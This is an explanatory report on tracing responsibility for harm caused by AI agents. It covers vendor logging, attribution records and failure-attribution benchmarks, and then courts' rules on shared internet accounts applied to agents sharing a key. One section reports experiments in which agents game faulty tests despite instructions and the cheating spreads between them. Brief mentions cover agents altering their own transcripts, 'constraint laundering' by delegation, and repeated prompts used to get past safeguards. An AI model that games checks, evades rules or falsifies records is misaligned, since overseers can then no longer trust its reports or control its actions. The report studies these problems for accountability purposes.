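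Keeping logs for longer also helps vendors detect attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slightly different prompts to get past a safeguard. Anthropic therefore introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models in June 2026. It expected customers to dislike the decision, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

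Both companies have since designed systems that let the customer store the text while automated software checks it for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected risk. The customer can see the full alert and decide whether to share the content. Anthropic planned to introduce its version in phases from autumn 2026. Its alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until that system is ready, some customers can use the widely available models in this group with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

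These systems protect confidential business data, but they return control of the text to the operator. If the retailer holds both the gateway log and the model log, the supplier again depends on the retailer's cooperation. The automated software could in principle search for a canary, but a dishonest operator could switch off or delete the storage it searches.

### Harm that has already ended

An authority cannot send a signal to an agent that has stopped, but any long enough text from the earlier exchange can serve as the signal if it appeared in only one of the sessions active at the time. For example, if the supplier's earlier answers contained order numbers, a vendor could search its log for them until the log was deleted.

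The supplier could prepare for this by putting a new random reference in every answer and recording it, much as a web server can record source ports before an attack. The references could also distinguish the retailer's forty runs, because each answer goes to only one run, so the vendor session containing its reference should be that run's session. By contrast, a combination of ordinary properties on a page that all forty runs had read would match all forty.

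### No vendor, or several customers behind one account

An operator who runs a model on their own computers leaves no vendor log. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, but argue that their method still covers many serious attackers, because hosted models are more capable and convenient. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty targets, and a lone operator who used two vendors' models to break into Mexican government bodies. These attacks show that some capable attackers use hosted models, but not what share do, since vendors are much more likely to discover misuse of their own services than of a model on somebody else's machine.

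Shared accounts are a more ordinary problem. A company that builds a product on a hosted model may send thousands of customers' requests through one vendor account. Even if the vendor finds the right session, it may know only the company's name. The company then has to use its own records to match the session to a customer. Anthropic lets API customers create profiles describing their end customers, which might shorten this step for companies that use them. If the company has no records linking sessions to customers, the vendor can tell the sessions apart but can't tell which customer was behind each one.

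## When several agents worked together, which one caused the harm?

A vendor's logs may identify the right account, but that account may have dozens of agents that assign work to one another. Suppose the supplier knows that the retailer's agents overwhelmed its service, and the retailer's complete logs show that run 17 sent the lookups. Run 17 may have only been following another agent's instructions.

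### The agent at the end of the chain

Suppose run 3 plans the retailer's price checks, run 9 divides the plan into tasks and delegates them, and run 17 carries out one task. Run 3's plan allowed 100 lookups an hour, but run 9 left that limit out of the task, and run 17 sent 5,000 an hour. Run 9 made the mistake, although it never contacted the supplier. If run 3 had set no limit, the mistake would have been in the plan. If run 9 had passed the limit on and run 17 had ignored it, run 17 would have made the mistake. The gateway log would look the same in all three cases.

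*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill (an add-on that gives an agent a new ability). The skill calls an external API, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system chose the skill while it was running, so an investigator would see which agent acted but not what led to the action.

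### What the record needs to contain

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes attaching an "attribution tuple", a fixed list of six fields, to every action in the log. SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and it is a design for enforcing rules while agents run. For one of run 17's lookups, the tuple might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | The person who started the work, then each agent in order | Employee, run 3, run 9, run 17 |
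| Planner | The agent that selected the action | Run 3 |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Run 17 |
| Tool | The tool it called | The supplier's price API |
| Authority | What everyone in the chain had permission to do | Look up prices |
| Constraints checked | The rules the system applied, with the results | Approved supplier: passed |

The authority field contains only the permissions that every member of the chain has. Suppose the employee and run 3 may look up prices and place orders, run 9 may look up prices and read stock levels, and run 17 may look up prices and send emails. The only permission they share is looking up prices. Delegation can therefore narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. But if the retailer's shared key also allows orders, the supplier will accept an order from run 17 even though the chain as a whole doesn't have that permission. Besanson wants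 tools to check the chain's authority as well as the key.

The last field helps locate the mistake. If the limit of 100 lookups appears among the constraints for run 3 but not for run 17, it got lost between them. Besanson uses the term "constraint laundering" for an agent getting around a rule by passing work to an agent without that rule. His design would make run 17 inherit the limit, but only if someone has declared it as a formal constraint. If it was just a sentence in run 3's plan, the investigator also needs the messages the agents sent one another.

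Nian and colleagues offer two ways to measure how much of the chain a log preserves. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log gives the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that an investigator can recover, counting back from the agent that acted until the first gap. Take four lookups that all had the same true chain of run 17, run 9, run 3 and the employee:

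| Lookup | Names in the log | Recovered links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | 4 |
| 2 | All four | 4 |
| 3 | Run 17 and run 9 | 2 |
| 4 | Run 17, run 3 and the employee | 1 |

Completeness is 2/4, or 50%, and depth is (4 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.75. The fourth lookup scores 1 because run 9 is missing, so nothing connects run 17 to run 3. Depth can mislead on its own, since recovering five links out of six gives a higher depth than recovering two out of two. Even perfect scores on both measures show only which agents were in the chain, not which one made the mistake.

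When agents influence one another in several directions, their actions may not form a single chain. Nian and colleagues suggest recording a network instead, with a link wherever one component's output influenced another's action.

Neither paper tested these ideas on a deployed multi-agent system. Besanson simulated a purchasing task with 1,000 orders and repeated it 50 times. The test checked only that every action had a non-empty attribution chain, so a chain containing one name would pass. The rules for passing constraints and authority between agents remain a proposal. Besanson also concedes that an attacker who controls when agents delegate could lengthen the chain until it is hard to interpret.

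Nian and colleagues tested parts of their approach separately, using their own tools. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, which are only indirect evidence of poor records. A layer that checks and logs each tool call added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason for not keeping a log. But that layer recorded the calling agent and its session, not the full chain behind the call.

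One way to recover authorship after the log is gone is to give each agent's text its own hidden statistical pattern. In a test with four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. The task is much easier than using a watermark to find one customer among millions, because there are so few candidates. The method could show which agent wrote a passage, but not which agents had read it.

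### Finding the mistake in a failed run

Someone still has to read the logs and decide where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that used tools such as web browsers to try to answer practical questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their judgments and settled those by discussion.

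The experts were looking for the "decisive error", the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The correction is hypothetical and replaces the agent's action with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the later steps adjust. In the retailer's case, the decisive error would be run 9's omission.

When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but it still succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with the 12% expected by chance.

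Newer methods do much better, mostly by giving the model less to read or more structure to work with. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that follows the dependencies between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which picks out the most unusual 20% of steps and passes them, with their immediate context, to an existing attribution method. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark the suspicious steps and trace their effects.

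In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another compares it with a second ranking at step 16, and the system answers at step 19 that the rankings have five films in common. The correct number is six. The ranking from step 12 includes the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the agent that compared the rankings at step 16 made the mistake.

| Method | Test material | Right agent | Right step |
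|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FALAT | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT | Who&When, hand-built system | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| DuoTrace | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | 300 runs with planted errors (89 for the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from better models. One of the 2025 methods has a model repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the mistake. With GPT-4o it found the right step in 13.6% of cases on average, and when Deng and colleagues ran it with the newer Qwen3.8-Max it reached 37.5%. The much higher scores on planted errors may not carry over to mistakes that arise naturally. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort these scores. A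 method could score well by learning where mistakes usually occur, without identifying what went wrong.

Following dependencies can also lead to an agent that only repeated another agent's error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks at selected handoffs whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In the paper's example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the final answer. Across 1,228 failed runs in five groups, the method matched or beat seven alternatives at finding the faulty step in every group. The handoff checks added a modest 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four groups where the researchers tested them separately.

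Keeping the agents' inputs seems to matter more. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy at finding the step where the mistake occurred fell from 30% to 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step to see what changed raised it to 33%. An operator that logs only what its agents wrote, not what they read, therefore makes the mistake much harder to find.

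### Disagreement about the right answer

Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would hold the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both answers are reasonable, but the second depends on what each agent was supposed to do as well as on what happened.

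*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that there is often no single right answer. Three experts each marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another considers it equally sensible to start by writing code.

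That result partly reflects the freedom to mark any number of steps. A clear rule can produce agreement, though someone has to choose the rule. When Chen and colleagues' annotators had to pick one agent and one step under a stricter definition, their first answers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

All these benchmarks concern failed tasks, not deliberate harm. The agents were trying to answer a question or fix some code and had no evident reason to hide their mistakes. After an attack, investigators may face agents that alter their own transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did. Attribution would probably be less accurate in such cases than the figures above suggest.

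### When one agent's conduct changes another's

Searching for one mistaken step can also miss how agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test anyway.

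When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work.

The 94% figure does not mean that teammates caused nearly all of this cheating. It appears to come from teams that produced their own records, so a problem that tempted one agent may have tempted the others too. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. If the share of agents that cheat is p₀ with none and p₁ with one, the share of the cheating due to seeing that cheat is

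(p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

provided that seeing a cheat never stops an agent that would have cheated anyway.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Share due to the teammate's cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, nearly half of the agents that cheated after seeing a cheat would probably have cheated anyway. One likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions, not written by any agent, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence, 4 cheated.

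A cheat still influenced other agents after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. The influence could also carry over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the new record was empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. An investigator who examined only the second problem would find no trace of the teammate whose cheat the agent had seen.

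Comparing the agents' code might not help either, because in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code. To find the influence, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure, versus 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

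The outcome depended on the model as well as the agents it worked with. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results therefore show that agents can change one another's conduct, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took on work at one another's request, which suggests that agents also influence one another outside experiments.

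### Causing harm and answering for it

Sometimes no single agent is decisive. Suppose the supplier's service fails at 10,000 lookups an hour and three runs each send 5,000. Stopping any one run would still leave 10,000, so none is decisive, although together they caused the failure. With only two such runs, stopping either would prevent the failure, so both would be decisive.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, can divide the contribution to the failure among the three runs. It takes the difference each run makes when it starts and averages it across every possible starting order. Here, the service always fails when the second run starts. Each run is second in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of one third. But the calculation does not show whether any of the runs did something wrong.

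Blaming a single agent is still useful for repairs. The retailer needs to know that run 9 drops limits, and it can test that diagnosis by correcting run 9 and trying again. A tool that names the right agent 72% of the time saves a lot of reading for this purpose, but it would be weak evidence against someone because it is wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

Legal responsibility is a separate question because it falls on people and companies, and depends on their duties, what they knew and what they authorised. Run 17 helped cause the flood, but the supplier cannot collect damages from run 17. An employee who never touched the supplier's service may have been responsible for setting a limit that every agent had to follow. The call chain and authority fields help connect an action to such a person, but do not establish whether they were at fault. If all three runs belong to the retailer,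 the supplier may not need to know which one made the mistake.

It matters much more when the chain crosses company boundaries. If a contractor operated run 9, the retailer would want to prove that the limit was still in the plan when its own agent handed over the work. Each company would hold only part of the record and might have good reason to keep it private. Whether they would share liability is a separate question. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to combine such partial records into one verdict without any company holding the whole record.

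## Was the account holder liable when the actual user was unknown?

A victim who cannot find the person responsible may instead sue the account holder. Most rulings on such suits come from copyright cases, because copyright owners can monitor BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and collect the IP addresses of people who share their films and music. The parties in these cases disputed who was liable when several people could have been using the same internet connection. They rarely disputed which connection the files had come from.

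Courts have given four answers:

- The account holder is not liable unless the claimant can show that they were the user.
- The account holder must explain who else had access.
- The account holder must secure the connection or find out who is using it.
- The internet provider is liable if it keeps serving a customer after being told about infringement.

### A name on the bill is not enough

*Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Thomas Gonzales* (McKeown, 2018) is a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. A film company had traced illegal copies of *The Cobbler* to an address in Portland, Oregon, and the internet provider, Comcast, identified the subscriber as Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. The company's lawyer concluded that Gonzales was probably not the infringer and did not regularly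 live there. Gonzales would not name the residents and staff without a court order. Questioning him under oath did not reveal who had shared the film, but the company still sued him.

The company claimed that Gonzales had either copied the film himself or helped someone else do so by failing to "secure, police and protect" his connection. McKeown rejected both claims. To claim that Gonzales had copied the film, the company had to allege facts from which a court could reasonably infer that he was the infringer. It alleged only that he was the subscriber and that he had not responded to the more than 400 infringement notices it said he had been sent. To claim that he had helped someone else, it had to allege that he had intentionally encouraged the infringement. McKeown warned that a duty to monitor a private connection would put at risk anyone who shares one with a relative or roommate, or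 who doesn't know how to lock out a neighbour.

The burden therefore stayed with the company, although Gonzales was much better placed to investigate. He testified that he had tried to find the infringer and had told everyone to stop. His staff had done the same, and none of them could identify who it was.

*Cobbler* left open how a copyright owner gets the subscriber's name. Judge Rao (2020) addressed this for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe*. Strike 3, which makes adult films, had recorded one IP address distributing its films 22 times in about a year. It asked for permission to make Comcast identify the subscriber.

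In 2018 the trial judge refused Strike 3's request and dismissed the case, reasoning that a relative or roommate might have been responsible and that a false accusation involving these films would be especially damaging. The judge also thought that Strike 3, which had filed nearly 2,000 similar suits in thirteen months, was using the courts to extract settlements.

The appeals court reversed that decision in 2020. Rao held that the content of the films was irrelevant and that the number of lawsuits did not prove a bad motive. To obtain the name, Strike 3 needed a realistic chance of suing the subscriber successfully, but did not have to prove that the subscriber was the infringer. Someone with long-term access to the connection was probably responsible, and that person was plausibly the subscriber.

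The 22 sightings make a passing guest unlikely, but a roommate would match all 22 just as well as the account holder. At trial, a US copyright owner must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If two adults share a home and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a one-half probability of being the user. A claim against either is then plausible but falls just short of that standard.

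The two rulings are compatible, because an address can be enough to obtain a subscriber's name even if that name may not be enough to continue the case. If Comcast's records had led to a coffee shop, a library or a care home, Rao thought the claim might have become implausible, and Strike 3's lawyer said the company would drop such a case immediately. The outcome is less clear for an ordinary household. McKeown wrote in general terms that being the subscriber does not by itself support an inference of guilt, whereas Rao accepted that inference for repeated activity over a year.

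Many subscribers settle before a court rules on whether they are liable. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order for the film company to pay Gonzales $17,222.40 in legal fees, which covered only the claim that he had helped someone else infringe. An innocent subscriber who cannot count on recovering such costs may find it cheaper to settle, so the requirement of proof mainly protects people who can afford to fight the claim in court.

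### Who else had access?

German courts also require the copyright owner to prove the infringement, but they expect more from the account holder. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG v Michael Strotzer* (2018) describes how the burden moves between the two sides:

1. The copyright owner shows that the file came from an address correctly linked to the account holder.
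2. If nobody else could have used the connection at the time, the court presumes that the account holder did it.
3. If the connection was insecure, or the account holder knowingly let others use it, that presumption no longer applies. The account holder must then explain who else had independent access and could have committed the infringement, and name them where appropriate.

A German subscriber in Gonzales's position would probably have had to say who lived and worked in the home. But the Munich court that referred the case understood German courts to make an exception for families, under which an account holder who named a relative with access did not have to say when or how that relative had used the connection.

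Michael Strotzer relied on that exception. On 8 May 2010 someone had used his connection to share an audiobook belonging to the publisher Bastei Lübbe. He denied doing it and said his computer had been switched off. His parents lived with him and could use the connection, but as far as he knew they had never heard of the audiobook, did not have it on their computer and did not use file-sharing software. If all of this was true, nobody in the household had shared it. A local court nevertheless dismissed the publisher's claim because the parents could have done it.

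The publisher had narrowed the possible users to three people but could not win against any of them. When it appealed, the Munich court asked the EU court whether this outcome was compatible with the EU's rules on enforcing copyright.

The EU court ruled that an account holder cannot avoid paying damages merely by naming a relative who might have had access. If the family exception also prevented a court from ordering the necessary evidence, it made the infringement impossible to prove and gave relatives "almost absolute protection".

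The EU court accepted that relatives may deserve protection from having to incriminate one another, and it did not make account holders automatically liable. Germany could keep its exception if copyright owners had another effective remedy, such as holding the account holder liable. The Munich court had to decide whether German law already offered such a remedy.

### Lock the network, or learn who is on it

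Asking an account holder for an explanation helps little when strangers use the connection. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a private person who left a Wi-Fi network without a password could be indirectly liable for a stranger's infringement. The court considered it reasonable to expect that person to secure the network.

*Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2016, concerned a business's open Wi-Fi. Tobias Mc Fadden sold and leased lighting and sound systems, and offered the Wi-Fi free to attract customers. In 2010 someone used it to share a piece of music that belonged to Sony. Mc Fadden denied doing it, and the Munich court was inclined to believe him but was considering holding him liable for leaving the network open.

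The EU court held that Sony could not claim damages from the account holder for what users of his network had done. EU law protected a business that merely provided access, even if it did not know who the user was, as long as it did not start the transmission, choose who received it, or select or change its content.

However, Sony could ask a court to order Mc Fadden to prevent further infringement, and it did not have to identify the user first. In its full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) considered the only three measures that the Munich court thought available:

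| Measure | EU court's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everything users send | Not allowed | EU law forbids a general duty to monitor |
| Shut down the connection | Not allowed | Too severe without first considering milder measures |
| Require a password | Allowed | Deters infringement, if users must reveal their identity to get it |

The condition that users identify themselves matters because a password written on the wall would leave everyone anonymous. Even a register of names would not show who had shared a particular file unless Mc Fadden also logged each device's connections, which the judgment does not require. The EU court wanted to discourage infringement, and having to give their names may deter users even if nobody can link a name to a particular file.

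### After the provider has been told

Copyright owners can notify a provider of infringements it doesn't know about. Under EU law, a company that hosted users' files had to remove illegal ones promptly once it knew about them, or risk losing its protection from liability. In Mc Fadden's case, the EU court refused to apply this condition to internet access providers because they no longer control information once they have transmitted it.

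In the United States, copyright owners argued that an access provider could at least disconnect the customer. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), appeals courts had for more than 50 years held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected providers from such claims only if they had a working policy for disconnecting repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, but it did not require them to monitor their customers.

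Sony and other music companies sued Cox, a large internet provider, in 2018. They had evidence that Cox kept serving accounts after repeated notices that someone was using them to download music illegally. Cox could not use the Act's protection because its disconnection policy had been inadequate. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for continuing to serve customers it knew would infringe.

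Under that rule, the music companies had to prove what Cox knew about an account and how it responded. They did not have to sue or identify the person in a household who had downloaded the music. Cox could have avoided liability by disconnecting the account, but that would have cut off everyone who shared it.

On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court overturned the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The justices ruled that contributory liability, meaning liability for helping someone else infringe, requires proof that the provider intended customers to use its service that way. Knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider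 "induced the infringement" or that its service "is tailored to that infringement". Neither applied to Cox, because it did not promote piracy and internet access has many lawful uses.

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to limiting the grounds for liability so strictly and would have left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers now had little reason to follow the 1998 Act's conditions. Sony had made a similar argument, and the majority replied that those conditions are only a defence and do not create liability.

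The decision leaves a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, in place. Under that doctrine, someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer can be liable even without knowing about the particular act. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. *Cox* is a copyright decision, so it does not settle when a provider is liable for fraud or a cyberattack, though Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to rely on it. Its first large effect may be on a music industry lawsuit that seeks as much as $2.6 billion from Verizon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026).

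### Which rules reward keeping records?

An account holder who thinks only about money will keep records if

(P(liable without records) − P(liable with records)) × damages

is greater than the cost of keeping them. Each rule changes these probabilities.

| Rule | Who must show what | Records worth keeping | Records worth avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability without proof | Claimant: that the account holder was the user | Few | Any that could incriminate the account holder or a relative |
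| Duty to explain | Account holder: who else had access, and perhaps when | A list of users, and router logs if the court wants details | Logs that incriminate the account holder |
| Duty to secure or identify | Claimant: that the infringement came through the network | Names of people who received the password | None in particular |
| Liability after notice | Claimant: that the provider knew and did not act | Notices received and action taken | Evidence of knowledge without action |

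Under *Cobbler*, someone in Gonzales's position is unlikely to be liable even without records, so keeping them has little financial value. Records can still help an innocent person avoid a long dispute, as when a router's records helped clear the man in Wales whose home police had searched. But an account holder with something to hide is better off without them.

A duty to explain makes records more valuable only if the court expects a detailed explanation. Suppose a court would hold an account holder liable 60% of the time without a router log and 10% of the time with one. For a €1,000 claim, the log is worth up to €500. If naming a relative were always enough to avoid liability, account holders would almost never be liable even without a log, so the log would be worth almost nothing. The EU court ruled that naming a relative is not always enough, which gave German account holders more reason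 to know who was using their connection.

The order considered in Mc Fadden's case would create a register of users' names, but only after a copyright owner had gone to court. Until then, an operator who could not be liable for damages had no financial reason to identify users. Some operators might close their networks rather than keep a register. Mc Fadden may well have objected to keeping one, since he had renamed his network in reference to a demonstration against excessive state surveillance.

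Liability after notice gives a provider a reason to track complaints about each account, so it knows which customers to disconnect, but it may prefer not to read them if knowledge makes it liable. The 1998 Act countered this by protecting only providers with a working disconnection policy. *Cox* weakens the incentive to ignore complaints, because knowledge alone no longer makes a provider liable, but it also weakens the incentive to track them, because the Act's protection matters less. Providers still need customer records for billing, and courts can still order them to name a subscriber.

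These incentives follow from the rules, but the judgments contain no figures on whether account holders kept more or fewer records as a result. Of the four rules, a duty to give a detailed explanation seems most likely to help find the actual user, because it falls on the person who can most easily keep the records. It is also intrusive, because Strotzer would have had to monitor his parents to explain when and how they had used the internet.

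## Who is responsible when several AI agents share one identity?

Courts were reluctant to make an account holder pay for file-sharing when nobody could say who had done it. A company that runs AI agents has a weaker excuse than Michael Strotzer, whose parents also had access to his internet connection, because the agents work for the company. But agents from several companies may share one key, and they may do damage together. The victim then has several possible defendants, each of whom can blame the others.

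### One operator runs every agent

When run 17 floods the supplier with lookups, the supplier can sue the retailer without knowing that run 17 exists. Vicarious liability similarly makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and Arbel and colleagues note that a corporation can be responsible even when nobody knows which employee was at fault. An AI agent is not an employee, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the retailer is responsible for how it used the program.

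Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount retroactively. *The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia found in 2024 that it was just part of the airline's website. Kolhe, who works for the identity-software company Okta, takes the case as evidence that companies need a trail from every agent's action to a named human, though the passenger won without one.

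The individual run matters more when the retailer denies fault. If no run had a limit on its lookups, the supplier can argue that the retailer was careless whichever run caused the flood. If thirty-nine runs had a limit and one did not, somebody has to find that run to learn why. An employee may have removed the limit, a contractor's software may have dropped it, or a thief may have been using the key. If the key was stolen, the retailer might owe nothing or be liable only for guarding it badly. The retailer also needs to find the run to repair the fault and recover money from a contractor who caused it.

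### Three operators share one key

Suppose AI agents from three small retailers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, access a supplier's system with one key, which Alder obtained and passed to the others. One agent deletes the supplier's stock records, which cost $90,000 to restore. The supplier's log shows only the key. On that day Alder's agents made 50% of the requests, Birch's 30% and Cedar's 20%. The example assumes the law allows a claim for this kind of loss. That is uncertain, because courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial harm.

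If request counts are the only evidence, the probability that Alder was responsible is exactly one half. That falls just short of the ordinary civil standard of proof, as it did for two adults sharing a home, so the supplier recovers nothing. If Alder had made 60% of the requests, it would have to pay for the entire loss by the same reasoning, despite a 40% chance that it was innocent. Courts are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone.

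Several doctrines change what the supplier has to prove:

| Rule | What the supplier must prove | How a company can escape | Who pays the $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Which company's agent did it, and that the company was at fault | It need prove nothing | Nobody, so the supplier bears the loss |
| Vicarious liability | That someone working for a particular company did wrong, but not who | By showing that the person was not acting for the company | That company, in full |
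| Joint and several liability | That all three were at fault and contributed to the same loss | By showing that it was not at fault or did not contribute | Any of them, in full; they then divide the cost among themselves |
| Alternative liability | That all three were careless and one of them caused the loss | By proving that its agent did not do it | Any company that cannot clear itself, in full |
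| Market-share liability | That the agents posed the same risk, and that companies with a substantial share of it are in court | By proving that its agent could not have done it | Alder $45,000, Birch $27,000, Cedar $18,000 |

Under vicarious liability, the supplier does not have to identify a run or an employee, but it still has to identify the company. Alder would be liable for Birch's agent only if the two had a closer relationship than a shared key, such as a partnership. Joint and several liability would not apply here either, because only one agent deleted anything.

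Alternative liability comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two quail hunters fired towards a third man and shot hit him in the eye and lip. He could not tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held that both hunters had been negligent and that each had to pay for the whole injury unless he proved that he had not caused it. A Brazilian court reached a similar result in a paternity case that Arbel and colleagues cite. A DNA test could not tell identical twins apart and neither would admit to being the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

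The doctrine is hard for the supplier to use because both hunters had fired. If Birch's agents only read prices, Birch did nothing comparable to firing a gun, and its use of a shared key only made the culprit harder to find. The supplier would have a better case if all three companies had let their agents delete records without any check. The doctrine also becomes harder to justify as the group grows. Each of two hunters has a 50% chance of being the culprit, but each of fifty operators behind a commercial gateway has only a 2% chance.

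The California Supreme Court faced a much larger group in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Up to 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not identify which had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court confirmed that no company would have to cover another's share. If Cedar were bankrupt, the supplier would therefore recover only $72,000.

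Market shares were a fair measure of risk because every company's pills were equally dangerous. Agents differ, so the number of requests can be misleading. If company i makes a share nᵢ of the requests and each of its requests has a relative risk rᵢ of causing this harm, its share of the total risk is

nᵢrᵢ / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + n₃r₃).

If Cedar's agents had wider permissions that made each of their requests five times as risky as the others', Cedar's share would rise from 20% to 1.0/1.8, or about 56%. Cedar would owe $50,000, Alder $25,000 and Birch $15,000. This calculation requires records of what each company's agents were permitted to do, and a company that has those records may also be able to show what its agents did.

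### Agents of different operators cause the harm together

Joint and several liability fits better when every company contributed. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each operated one of the three runs that together overloaded the supplier's service, and the outage cost $90,000. Each can truthfully say the service would have failed even without its run. Courts generally reject that defence, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a loss the three caused together.

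If all three were careless, the supplier can collect the full $90,000 from Alder, which can then claim $30,000 each from Birch and Cedar if all three were equally at fault. If Cedar is bankrupt, Alder and Birch cover its share. This rule, called joint and several liability, varies by place, and many US states have restricted it. In 1986, California limited it for other losses but kept it for financial ones. The supplier also has to prove carelessness, and a company that stayed within the supplier's published limits, unaware of the others, may not have been careless.

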